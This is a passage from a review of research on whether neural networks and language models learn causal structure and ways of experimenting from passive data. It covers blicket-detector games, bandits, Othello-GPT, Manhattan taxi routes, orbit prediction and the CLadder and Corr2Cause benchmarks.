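A year earlier, behaviour cloning had done badly on a similar problem. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used a "blicket detector", a machine that psychologists invented for studying children. It lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Depending on the type of rule, it takes either any one blicket or a combination to turn it on. The learner tries out objects and then takes a quiz on which of three objects are blickets, with a top score of 3.

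Clones scored between −0.16 and 0.22. But they had no memory, so they couldn't use the results of their own experiments. Their training data also came from random behaviour or from reinforcement-learning agents that explored too little. A decision transformer, which has a memory and receives a target reward, scored 0.16 when trained on random behaviour. It scored 2.37 when the random policy that produced its training data had to explore for 15 steps before the quiz.

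Kosoy and colleagues' results are what we would expect from the formal argument, whose first two steps require the learner to remember its results and the demonstrations to contain enough experiments. They also show how much Lampinen and colleagues' success depended on a near-optimal expert and unlimited demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their graphs were small, had no feedback loops and offered few possible experiments. They say they are not claiming that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect further training through interaction to produce more robust strategies.

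### Language models as blicket testers

Ordinary text contains far messier records of experiments than these demonstrations, so it matters how well language models experiment without a worked example. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. With eight objects and two possible rules ("any blicket" or "all the blickets together"), there are 2⁹ = 512 hypotheses. A simple program that always chose the test expected to eliminate the most hypotheses found the answer every time.

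GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and the other models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule. Some models sometimes narrowed down the hypotheses more slowly than random testing would. Poor choice of tests was one cause, since under the "all" rule every model improved when it received test results from the program instead of from another language model. But only DeepSeek-R1 then came close to a perfect score, so most models also drew wrong conclusions from ideal evidence.

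Human adults have the same bias towards "any" rules, and GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that the models absorbed it from human writing. If so, the models learned people's bad habits as experimenters along with their good ones through passive training. The researchers largely removed the bias by having a model list many different hypotheses and then choose tests to eliminate them.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and people on a four-object version. The table gives the number of games in which the player identified both the rule and the right objects.

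| Player | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

GPT-5 therefore did better than the average adult under both rules. In the "all" games it solved, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for adults who succeeded. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the top human players under the "all" rule, but they define top players as people who got everything right.

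They also had other adults watch the tests that the people in the table ran, along with the results. Under the "all" rule, 45% of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests. The watchers in Sobel and Kushnir's experiment had also done worse than those who made the choices.

None of the language models in these two studies was a base model. Their developers had trained all of them further, to follow instructions or to reason, so the scores can't show how much of the skill came from predicting text. (A later section covers how 2026 research agents choose experiments in larger systems.)

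### Teaching better experiments by imitation

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) tests more directly whether a language model can learn to experiment by imitation. It uses the psychologist Peter Wason's game, in which a player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and proposes other triples to find the rule. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and the player suspects "even numbers that go up by two". Proposing 8, 10, 12 wouldn't distinguish that rule from "any increasing numbers", because it fits both. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would, because it fits only the second. Models tended to solve more games when they more often proposed triples that their current guess ruled out.

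The researchers prompted Qwen3 models to propose triples that were opposite in some way to the previous one, which improved the models' results. They then trained models to imitate the choices made under this prompt, without showing them the prompt. The 72,000 recorded choices came from both solved and unsolved games, so the training did not select for success. When an 8-billion-parameter model learned from the choices of a 32-billion-parameter one, its success rate on new rules almost tripled.

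The habit also carried over to the blicket detector, which was not part of this training. Models of both sizes did better on the blicket test after learning from their own prompted choices in the number game, though they improved less than when they received the prompt directly. This supports the idea that a model can learn a general way of experimenting from records. But the models in the blicket test had produced the records themselves, and their training had already gone beyond text prediction, so this was not a test of purely passive learning.

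### Knowing when to stop experimenting

Another part of the procedure is deciding how long to keep experimenting when every trial uses up a chance to earn. Slot-machine games, or bandits, test this. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested language models on such games by describing the game and all earlier results in the prompt. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), summarising the early findings in *When Greedy Wins*, report that without careful prompting, most models settle too soon on whichever machine looks best.

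Chen and colleagues then had Qwen 2.5 models learn from an expert. They used the Instruct versions, which had already had training beyond text prediction. The expert was a standard algorithm called UCB, which gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest. In the version they used, the score is

average reward so far + 0.5 × √(ln t / N)

where t is the number of pulls so far and N is how many of them went to that arm. The second term is a bonus for arms that the player knows little about. After 52 pulls, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 50 pulls scores about 0.74, while an arm that has averaged 0.5 over two pulls scores about 1.20, so UCB tries the second arm again.

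One group of models imitated 32,000 of UCB's decisions, with the calculation written out each time. Another group trained on their own play with reinforcement learning. Both performed about as well as UCB, even in games six times longer than those in training. When the type of payout changed, for example from continuous amounts to win-or-lose, reinforcement learning transferred better than imitation.

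Both groups were more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring too early, which can mean abandoning the best arm for good after a few unlucky pulls. The averages hid this weakness. Some models that learned by reinforcement to match UCB's choices even earned more than UCB by exploring less. Practice therefore didn't fix the problem, probably because stopping early usually works well in short games and the occasional very bad result barely affects the average.

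*In-Context Curiosity* (2025) reports that transformers trained only on a fixed set of recorded bandit games explore too little. It makes them explore more by changing the training objective to favour actions whose results a second, learned predictor is uncertain about. The model still trains on the same recorded games, without any interaction.

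## World models in sequence models trained on small, known worlds

A network that only predicts text cannot experiment, so it has to learn the facts of a world from its training sequences. It is hard to check whether a large language model has done so, because nobody has a complete description of the world its text is about. Researchers therefore train small networks on sequences from worlds whose rules they know exactly, such as board games. This lets them compare what a network has learned with the truth and withhold chosen facts from its training data.

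### Reading and editing internal activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. Probing means training a second, much simpler program, called a probe, to predict a fact about the world from these numbers, such as whether a square on a board is empty. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the activations contain the information. But a powerful probe might do most of the computation itself, so researchers also apply the same kind of probe to an untrained network with random weights for comparison.

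A network may also contain information that it never uses. To test for this, researchers edit the activations until the probe decodes a different fact, then let the network finish its computation and check whether the output changes to match. A successful edit shows that the internal state affects the output. It doesn't show that the network can predict the effects of intervening in the world it was trained to predict, because the researchers intervened only on the network.

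### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on the colours of many discs.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. Its input was a list of moves, with one symbol for each playable square and no indication that a board existed or which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every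 game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Two-layer probes were wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations to change one disc and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game can reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never encountered those boards, so it must have been computing legal moves from its internal board.

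The linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong variable. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, not as black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe can't undo that alternation because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, and the researchers could edit the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations.

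The network seems to use more than its internal board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it increasingly often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once most squares are full. But edits to the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game.

Later studies mostly support the original finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, all learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. A probe could score well just by tracking who placed each disc, since that gives the right colour for any disc that never flipped. To address this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with baselines that ignore flips, and concludes that the evidence for a world model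 is strongest for the "mine" and "yours" encoding.

Othello is an unusually easy world for a passive learner. The moves so far completely determine the board, so no hidden factor can influence both a move and its result. Watching a move therefore reveals almost as much about its effect as making the move would. The random games also cover a wide range of positions. Othello-GPT shows that a network can reconstruct a hidden state from a record of actions, but not that it can tell causes from correlations.

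### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves can be a weak test of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and play that continues until the board is full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, after two sequences that lead to different states, the model correctly identifies which continuations are allowed in one state but not the other.

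They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One dataset contained the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another contained the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks. To test the models on detours, they sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

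| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from the model's activations 91% of the time. But random detours at 1% of turns reduced the share of its routes that were valid from 99% to 69%.

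Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. Occasional errors in the model's routes don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction was much closer to the real Manhattan.

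Coverage can explain much of the difference between the models. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so the first two datasets contain little information about how to recover from one. The same pattern appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both stricter tests and played almost perfect games even when the researchers forced moves on it. The one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as it faced forced moves. These results are compatible with the theorems that competence implies a world model, because those theorems require an agent to do well from every state it may reach, and the shortest-route model can't.

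Coverage doesn't explain why even the random-walk model scored only 0.50 on compression. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) attributes part of the problem to a taxi model losing track of its position on unusual rides. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the routes already travelled, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but a probe could still read the correct intersection at the end of those routes 99.8% of the time. A correction aimed at the tracking errors raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. A low compression score can therefore reflect poor tracking on long routes as well as a faulty map.

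The network's design and training objective matter too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, while making the layers wider hardly helped. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that the network handled detours better after a change to the training objective. Neither change required the network to choose its own routes during training.

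### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler predicted planetary orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If a collision knocks a planet off course, its old ellipse no longer applies, but Newton's law still gives the new path.

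Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law of gravitation. The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, but its force predictions were poor.

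They also trained the network to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

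The transformer was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had to infer the masses from positions. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. The input therefore contained almost no information about a quantity needed to predict the force. This doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

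*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training, symbols for neighbouring positions were no more alike than symbols for distant ones. The trained network had only partly learned which positions were close together, and without accurate positions it couldn't compute distances or forces reliably.

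In their own simulations, they used ordinary numbers for coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which stopped small prediction errors from building up. The network still didn't learn Newton's law when given 100 past positions. A linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but explained only about 90% of the variance in the force. When the network received only the last two positions, the probe explained 99.9% of the variance in the force but recovered the ellipse much less accurately. Two positions give the planet's location and approximate velocity, which are enough to predict its motion with Newton's law if the sun's mass is known. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, which made the task easier than the original one.

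The network that learned ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the best predictor would therefore have meant choosing the network that did not represent the force accurately. The restriction to two positions was an assumption from outside the data, like the assumptions that make causal effects identifiable. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would perform better in unfamiliar situations. Testing this would require disturbing a planet and checking the predictions.

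Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that ended in the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one with no earlier training scored 0.708. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. A network can therefore use an accurate internal board to predict legal moves without relying on it to learn a new task.

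### Learning causal systems from text

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested more directly whether a network can learn causal structure. They created every system of a simple kind, with four variables in a fixed order. Each variable is the sum of a constant, random noise and the earlier variables multiplied by weights. The four constants and six weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems.

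They gave each system an arbitrary four-letter name and described it in an invented language. Some strings listed the variables' values after someone had fixed the values of at most two of them. Others gave worked answers to questions at the imagining level. For example, suppose V₂ equals V₁ plus noise, and someone observes V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1.1. The noise must have been 0.1, so if V₁ had been 2, V₂ would have been 2.1.

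A transformer learned to predict the next symbol in these strings. For 1,000 of the systems, the training data contained only reports of values, with no worked answers. The transformer still answered questions about these systems with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average answer. It did equally well on systems whose training data included worked answers, so it had not simply memorised those answers.

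Linear probes could read the constants and weights from the activations with 50% to 100% accuracy at the best layer for each, compared with 33% for guessing. In one example, the researchers edited the activations to change a weight from 0 to 1, and the network's answers changed to those of the altered system.

This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The network had interventional data, and all the systems had the same linear form, with independent noise and a known order of variables. For such systems, interventional data are enough to answer questions at the imagining level. The network learned how to do this from the worked answers for the other 58,049 systems. It acquired both causal facts and a way to reason with them passively, without running any experiments of its own.

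*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) reports a less favourable result. The researchers generated a causal world with a known graph and true-or-false variables, described it in text, and further trained existing language models on the descriptions. The models learned individual mechanisms, such as how one variable responds to its direct causes, and could handle a shifted distribution if the training data included some examples from it. But they had trouble combining mechanisms into new causal chains, dealing with scenarios with a new structure, and transferring what they had learned to related tasks.

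The two studies test different kinds of generalisation. Butkus and Kriegeskorte asked familiar kinds of question about systems whose worked answers were missing from the training data, after training the network on tens of thousands of similar systems. All the systems had the same four variables in the same order, so the worked answers for other systems included chains of every possible length. The ICLR paper tested chains that were absent from training. A network could learn to follow the kinds of chain in its training data without learning a general rule for joining mechanisms together.

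That probably accounts for much of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in other ways. One trained a new network on linear systems with numerical values, while the other adapted existing language models to true-or-false mechanisms. A fairer comparison would train Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network without any worked answers involving the longest chains, then test it on those chains. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that training on varied systems matters. It found that transformers can answer imagining-level questions from examples in their input, and that varied training data and deeper models were important for this.

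### When observations and interventions disagree

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's systems had no hidden confounders. Transformers can learn to infer hidden causes in simple settings, and *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that this ability carries over to contexts held out of training. The problem is harder when a confounder makes observations suggest an effect in the opposite direction from the true one.

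In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) created 50 such worlds. In each, raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes the two negatively correlated. Small transformers received four records from a world and had to predict Y after somebody set X. Every training question was about an intervention, but the kind of record in the input varied by network.

| Records in the input | Correct direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
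|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 worlds | 14 worlds | 29 worlds |
| Two observations and two interventions on X | 18 worlds | 13 worlds | 19 worlds |
| Four interventions on X | 41 worlds | 5 worlds | 4 worlds |

The failures with four observations are unsurprising, because observations alone don't determine the effect. The failures in the mixed case are more revealing, because the network still often followed the correlation even though the input included interventions on X. Adding two more interventions didn't solve the problem. When Xun removed the observations from the input without retraining the network, the network gave the correct direction in seven of the nine worlds tested. It had therefore learned to use interventions but gave too much weight to observations when both were present.

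When networks received only observations, training them on a larger share of questions about interventions made their predicted effects larger but no more likely to have the correct direction. A network with 0.93 billion parameters (about 36 times as many as the small networks) still predicted the wrong direction in 31.8% of worlds when given mixed records, compared with 6% when the records contained only interventions.

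## What language models trained on text know about causes

Human writing mixes kinds of evidence even more freely than the records in Xun's experiment do. It includes reports that two things tend to occur together, descriptions of experiments, and direct statements of what causes what. A language model trained on such text might acquire several different abilities.

| Ability | Example question | What it takes |
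|---|---|---|
| Recalling causal facts | Does altitude affect temperature, or does temperature affect altitude? | Having read the answer or something close to it |
| Applying causal rules to a stated problem | Motivation affects both who joins a programme and who finds work. Given these percentages for each group, does joining help? | Choosing the right calculation and doing it correctly |
| Inferring a new causal structure | In a system of three variables with nothing hidden, A and B each correlate with C, but A is independent of B. Does A directly cause C? | Working out which graphs fit |

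The answer to the last question is yes, assuming faithfulness, because only a collider at C fits.

Few of the models researchers have tested learned only from other people's text. Developers trained GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their successors further with reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own outputs. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer, received more of this training. A recent GPT model is therefore not a purely passive learner, even with its reasoning switched off. Researchers can directly test what passive training can achieve only with base models, which have not had this further training.

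### Recalling causal facts

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models were very good at identifying which of two variables causes the other. They tested the models on real cause-effect pairs that Mooij, Peters and colleagues had assembled for testing statistical methods. The models received only the names of the variables, not the measurements, so they could not have inferred the direction from data.

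*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out that some of the pairs are also strange, such as the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk.

Picking a direction for two variables that are known to be linked is easier than drawing a whole causal graph. Zečević and colleagues asked models about every pair of variables in six small graphs with known answers. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the true links and most of the links it names are true. GPT-4 averaged between 51 and 64 on five of the graphs. The sixth graph was about an earthquake and had a variable called "John calls", and GPT-4 replied that it had no information about John.

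### Applying rules to a stated problem

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Each question describes a causal graph and usually gives some probabilities. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question gives the model all the information it needs, so CLadder tests formal reasoning rather than knowledge of the world.

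*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested old and new models on 9,866 new CLadder questions generated for the study. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% correctly, barely better than guessing, and GPT-4 answered 71.0%. GPT-5.5 reached 81.4% without reasoning and 94.7% with it.

Clarke and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from shortcuts. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features such as a question's length, a few of its numbers and whether it contained words like "increase", and the classifier got 87% of the questions right. Thousands of CLadder questions have been online since 2023, so newer language models may have picked up the same patterns in training. When the researchers deleted the description of the causal graph, the accuracy of five recent models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even with the probabilities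 removed, the models stayed well above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but it was almost always wrong once the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

The results for individual types of question make the shortcut explanation less convincing:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an action | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
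| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual (imagining) | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

The collider questions have the easiest shortcut, because their wording alone determines the answer. If GPT-5.5 had learned CLadder's patterns, it should have done well on these questions without reasoning, but its accuracy was close to chance. The random forest found no usable shortcut in the counterfactual questions, yet GPT-5.5 with reasoning answered nearly all of them correctly.

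The researchers also tried CounterBench, a similar set of questions from a different group. The random forest scored 79.1% there without further training, so some of CLadder's shortcuts carry over. But every GPT model, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder does not generalise. They acknowledge that the GPT models can't be relying on the same combination of features as the random forest. Oddly, models of such different ability all scored at chance, perhaps partly because they were instructed to answer in one word.

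CLadder also has a weakness that doesn't depend on what the models have read. In questions about the average effect of an action, comparing the first two percentages nearly always gives the right answer. This comparison is the correct method when there is no confounding, so a right answer doesn't show that a model can tell seeing from doing. Worlds like Xun's, in which a confounder reverses the correlation, would be a harder test.

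In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what reinforcement learning adds to this ability. They gave Qwen2.5 models complete descriptions of random ten-variable systems and asked for exact probabilities. When a system is fully described, questions about interventions are usually easier than questions about observations, because setting a variable takes less calculation than working backwards from its observed value.

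Reinforcement learning made the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters more accurate and less likely to confuse intervening with observing. It barely helped the 3-billion-parameter model, which had almost never managed the calculation before. The training therefore seems to have strengthened an ability that the larger models already had. But all the models had been instruction-tuned before this training, so the ability may not have come from text prediction alone.

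Language models still have some trouble with causal language. *ClimateCause* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to identify causal chains in statements from climate reports. The researchers examined 45 statements that contained no chain. In 37, the model named just one or two events as members of a chain under at least one version of the prompt. The researchers suggest that their abstract definition of a chain may have confused the model, but the error persisted in 23 statements when they supplied the causal graph.

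### Inferring structure from correlations

The causal hierarchy theorem limits the third ability most directly. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this ability called Corr2Cause. Each question lists all the correlations and independences among two to six variables, rules out hidden variables, and proposes a causal claim. The right answer is yes only if the claim holds in every graph in the Markov equivalence class.

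None of the 17 models did well. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29.1, compared with 20.4 for random guessing. Even that comparison flatters it, because answering yes to every question scores 26.4. GPT-3 Curie, a base model, did exactly that. The other base models were no better:

- GPT-3 Ada never correctly answered yes.
- GPT-3 Babbage and LLaMA-7B said yes to nearly everything.
- GPT-3 Davinci, the largest, was right in 16.6% of the cases where it said yes, when yes was the right answer to 15.2% of all the questions.

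Fine-tuning GPT-3 Davinci on more than 200,000 examples raised its score to 85.5. Jin and colleagues then reversed the alphabet in the test questions, so that A became Z and B became Y, and the score fell to 47.0. The model had evidently learned patterns tied to particular letters.

Later researchers got much better results by having models work in steps. The standard procedure, the PC algorithm, finds which variables are directly connected, then identifies the colliders, then works out which other arrows have only one possible direction. The last step is to check the claim against every graph that remains. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) asked models for one step at a time. This improved the results of five models, even when the wording and variable names were changed.

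*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. When one prompt described the whole algorithm, o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6. With a separate prompt for each step, the scores rose to 83.8 and 79.8. Models therefore no longer perform near chance, as they did in 2023, at least when told which algorithm to use, though carrying out a known procedure is a lesser achievement than choosing or inventing one.

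Long reasoning can also go wrong at a single step. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) describes a model that wrote 47,000 characters about a five-variable problem. In the path B → E ← A, it called A the collider instead of E. It then ruled out an arrow from A to D and reached the wrong answer.

Models that can act don't need to infer everything from correlations, and *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) argues for letting them act. In *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), models had to discover a hidden causal structure through trial and error. When Gemini 3 Flash received the situation as text, it succeeded every time, averaging 9.08 attempts, fewer than human participants needed. Adding images made most models worse. As with the blicket detector, the model learned about the new system through its own actions, and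 it had been trained on more than text prediction.

### Parrots and readers

Zečević and colleagues argue that language models reproduce causal knowledge without having a causal model of their own. Their explanation starts from a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, which is that observational data can contain statements about causes.

They illustrate this with the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. As with the two coins, a table of these two variables can't show whether chocolate produces laureates or national wealth explains both. A sentence stating that chocolate has no effect answers the question, and a model can learn to repeat that sentence without seeing the table.

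Zečević and colleagues use the term "meta" causal model for a system whose data contain causal facts about another system. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if the relevant fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error. It would learn false statements in the same way.

Supporters of learning from text accept most of this description but draw a different conclusion. Text records what people changed, what happened next and why they thought it happened, so reading it differs from watching an undisturbed system. Pearl conceded something similar about ChatGPT. People also learn most of their science by reading, without doing the experiments themselves. On this view, a model can learn general rules from text as well as individual facts, just as the agents in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments learned a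 way of experimenting.

The two sides make different predictions about causal structures that no training text describes. If the conjecture is correct, a model should get these structures right only by luck. If models can learn rules, they should succeed whenever the question or an experiment supplies the missing facts.

Zečević and colleagues tested language models with chains such as "A causes B, B causes C", in which some of the variables were invented words like "Quab" and "Blaong". On the six questions that used only invented words, GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got them all right. GPT-4 also got every question right in a longer test that used letters as variables, though an earlier version of that test had been online before GPT-4 was trained.

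The older models' failures are hard to interpret. OPT, a base model, got 20% of the questions with letters right, largely because it often repeated the question instead of answering. Worked examples raised its score to 80%, but mostly because they got it to answer yes, which is correct for 75% of the questions. GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the prompt attributed this claim to most people and ended with "but in reality", GPT-3 completed the sentence correctly. GPT-3 had the information, but the prompt determined whether it continued the text as someone who knew the answer would.

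The strict version of the conjecture doesn't fit the later results. The reasoning models on Corr2Cause could not have solved hundreds of abstract problems by recalling facts about altitude or chocolate. A defender could reply that the models are repeating a procedure from their training text, or from the prompt, without understanding it. Zečević and colleagues compare this with children who apply the steps of an arithmetic method mechanically. But a procedure that works on new problems is useful for predicting the results of actions, wherever it came from. Zečević and colleagues' own definition counts a model as causal with respect to a question if it can give the right interventional answer, whatever the source.

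Another test would be to ask a model about causal discoveries made after its training data end. A model that only recites its training data should do no better than guessing. A better score could come from real inference or from earlier papers that hinted at the discoveries.

### Does causal confusion limit scaling?

In a 2022 LessWrong post, *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, David Krueger and colleagues argued that making language models larger might not be enough for them to learn causal relationships, because training them to minimise prediction error on a fixed dataset rewards any correlation that improves prediction, whether or not it is causal.

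Their example involves shorts and ice cream. Suppose that on sunny days 80% of people wear shorts and 60% buy ice cream, and on cloudy days 20% wear shorts and 10% buy ice cream. Within each kind of weather, the two are unrelated. A model that can't see the weather has to predict ice cream from shorts:

| Where the data come from | Share of people in shorts who buy ice cream |
|---|---|
| A town that is sunny on half of all days | 50% |
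| A town that is sunny on a tenth of all days | 25% |
| Equal amounts of data from both | 42% |

The prediction from the combined data is wrong in both towns. More data of the same kind won't help unless the model can identify the town. These numbers also don't measure the effect of handing out free shorts, which would not change ice cream sales.

The next step in the argument is that people will use such models to act, and the old correlations will then fail, as the correlation with the brake light did for the cloned driver. Further training might fix this, or it might teach the model new misleading correlations. Krueger and colleagues thought this problem was likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts. They thought it was less likely to stop models from becoming highly competent, but likely enough to take seriously.

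Readers raised several objections:

- A large network can infer hidden variables from context. A text about a town usually contains clues to its climate. Krueger and colleagues answered that a model can guess at hidden variables but can't confirm its guesses without labels or interventional data.
- A larger model compresses its data better, which should favour the true causal structure over a patchwork of coincidences. This may remove some false cues, but it doesn't help with mirror-image explanations like those of the two coins.
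- A model may learn both the causal relation and the misleading correlation. A small amount of further training could then teach it which one to use.

Thomas argues against the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that large models converge on a shared picture of reality, by citing the limits of observational data. Thomas suggests that models may converge because developers train them in similar ways. Like Krueger and colleagues' argument, this one applies fully only to facts that nobody has written down, since text can state the results of interventions directly.

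Results since 2022 are mixed. Causal confusion has not stopped models that began with text prediction from solving most CLadder questions or discovering hidden structures by acting. But those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, and Krueger and colleagues had left open whether further training would fix causal confusion. They worried that models would learn new correlations, and GPT-3 did when it was fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, learning patterns that failed when the letters naming the variables changed.

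Reinforcement learning has done better than supervised fine-tuning in at least one comparison. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved models' answers about new kinds of causal structure and that the improvement carried over from code to ordinary language, while supervised fine-tuning failed to generalise. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as a 72-billion-parameter model without it.

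Krueger and colleagues also predicted that a model would probably improve suddenly if it lost its causal confusion during further training. Much of the jump on Corr2Cause from GPT-4 to o3-mini, which might look like an example, may come from working through problems in order, since Sgouritsa and colleagues had already improved models' results just by asking for one step at a time.

These results don't settle how much models can learn about causes from text prediction alone, because the base models tested date from 2023 or earlier. A fairer test would give a recent base model a few worked examples that show how to answer, then ask it about new systems in which the correlation and the causal effect have opposite signs.

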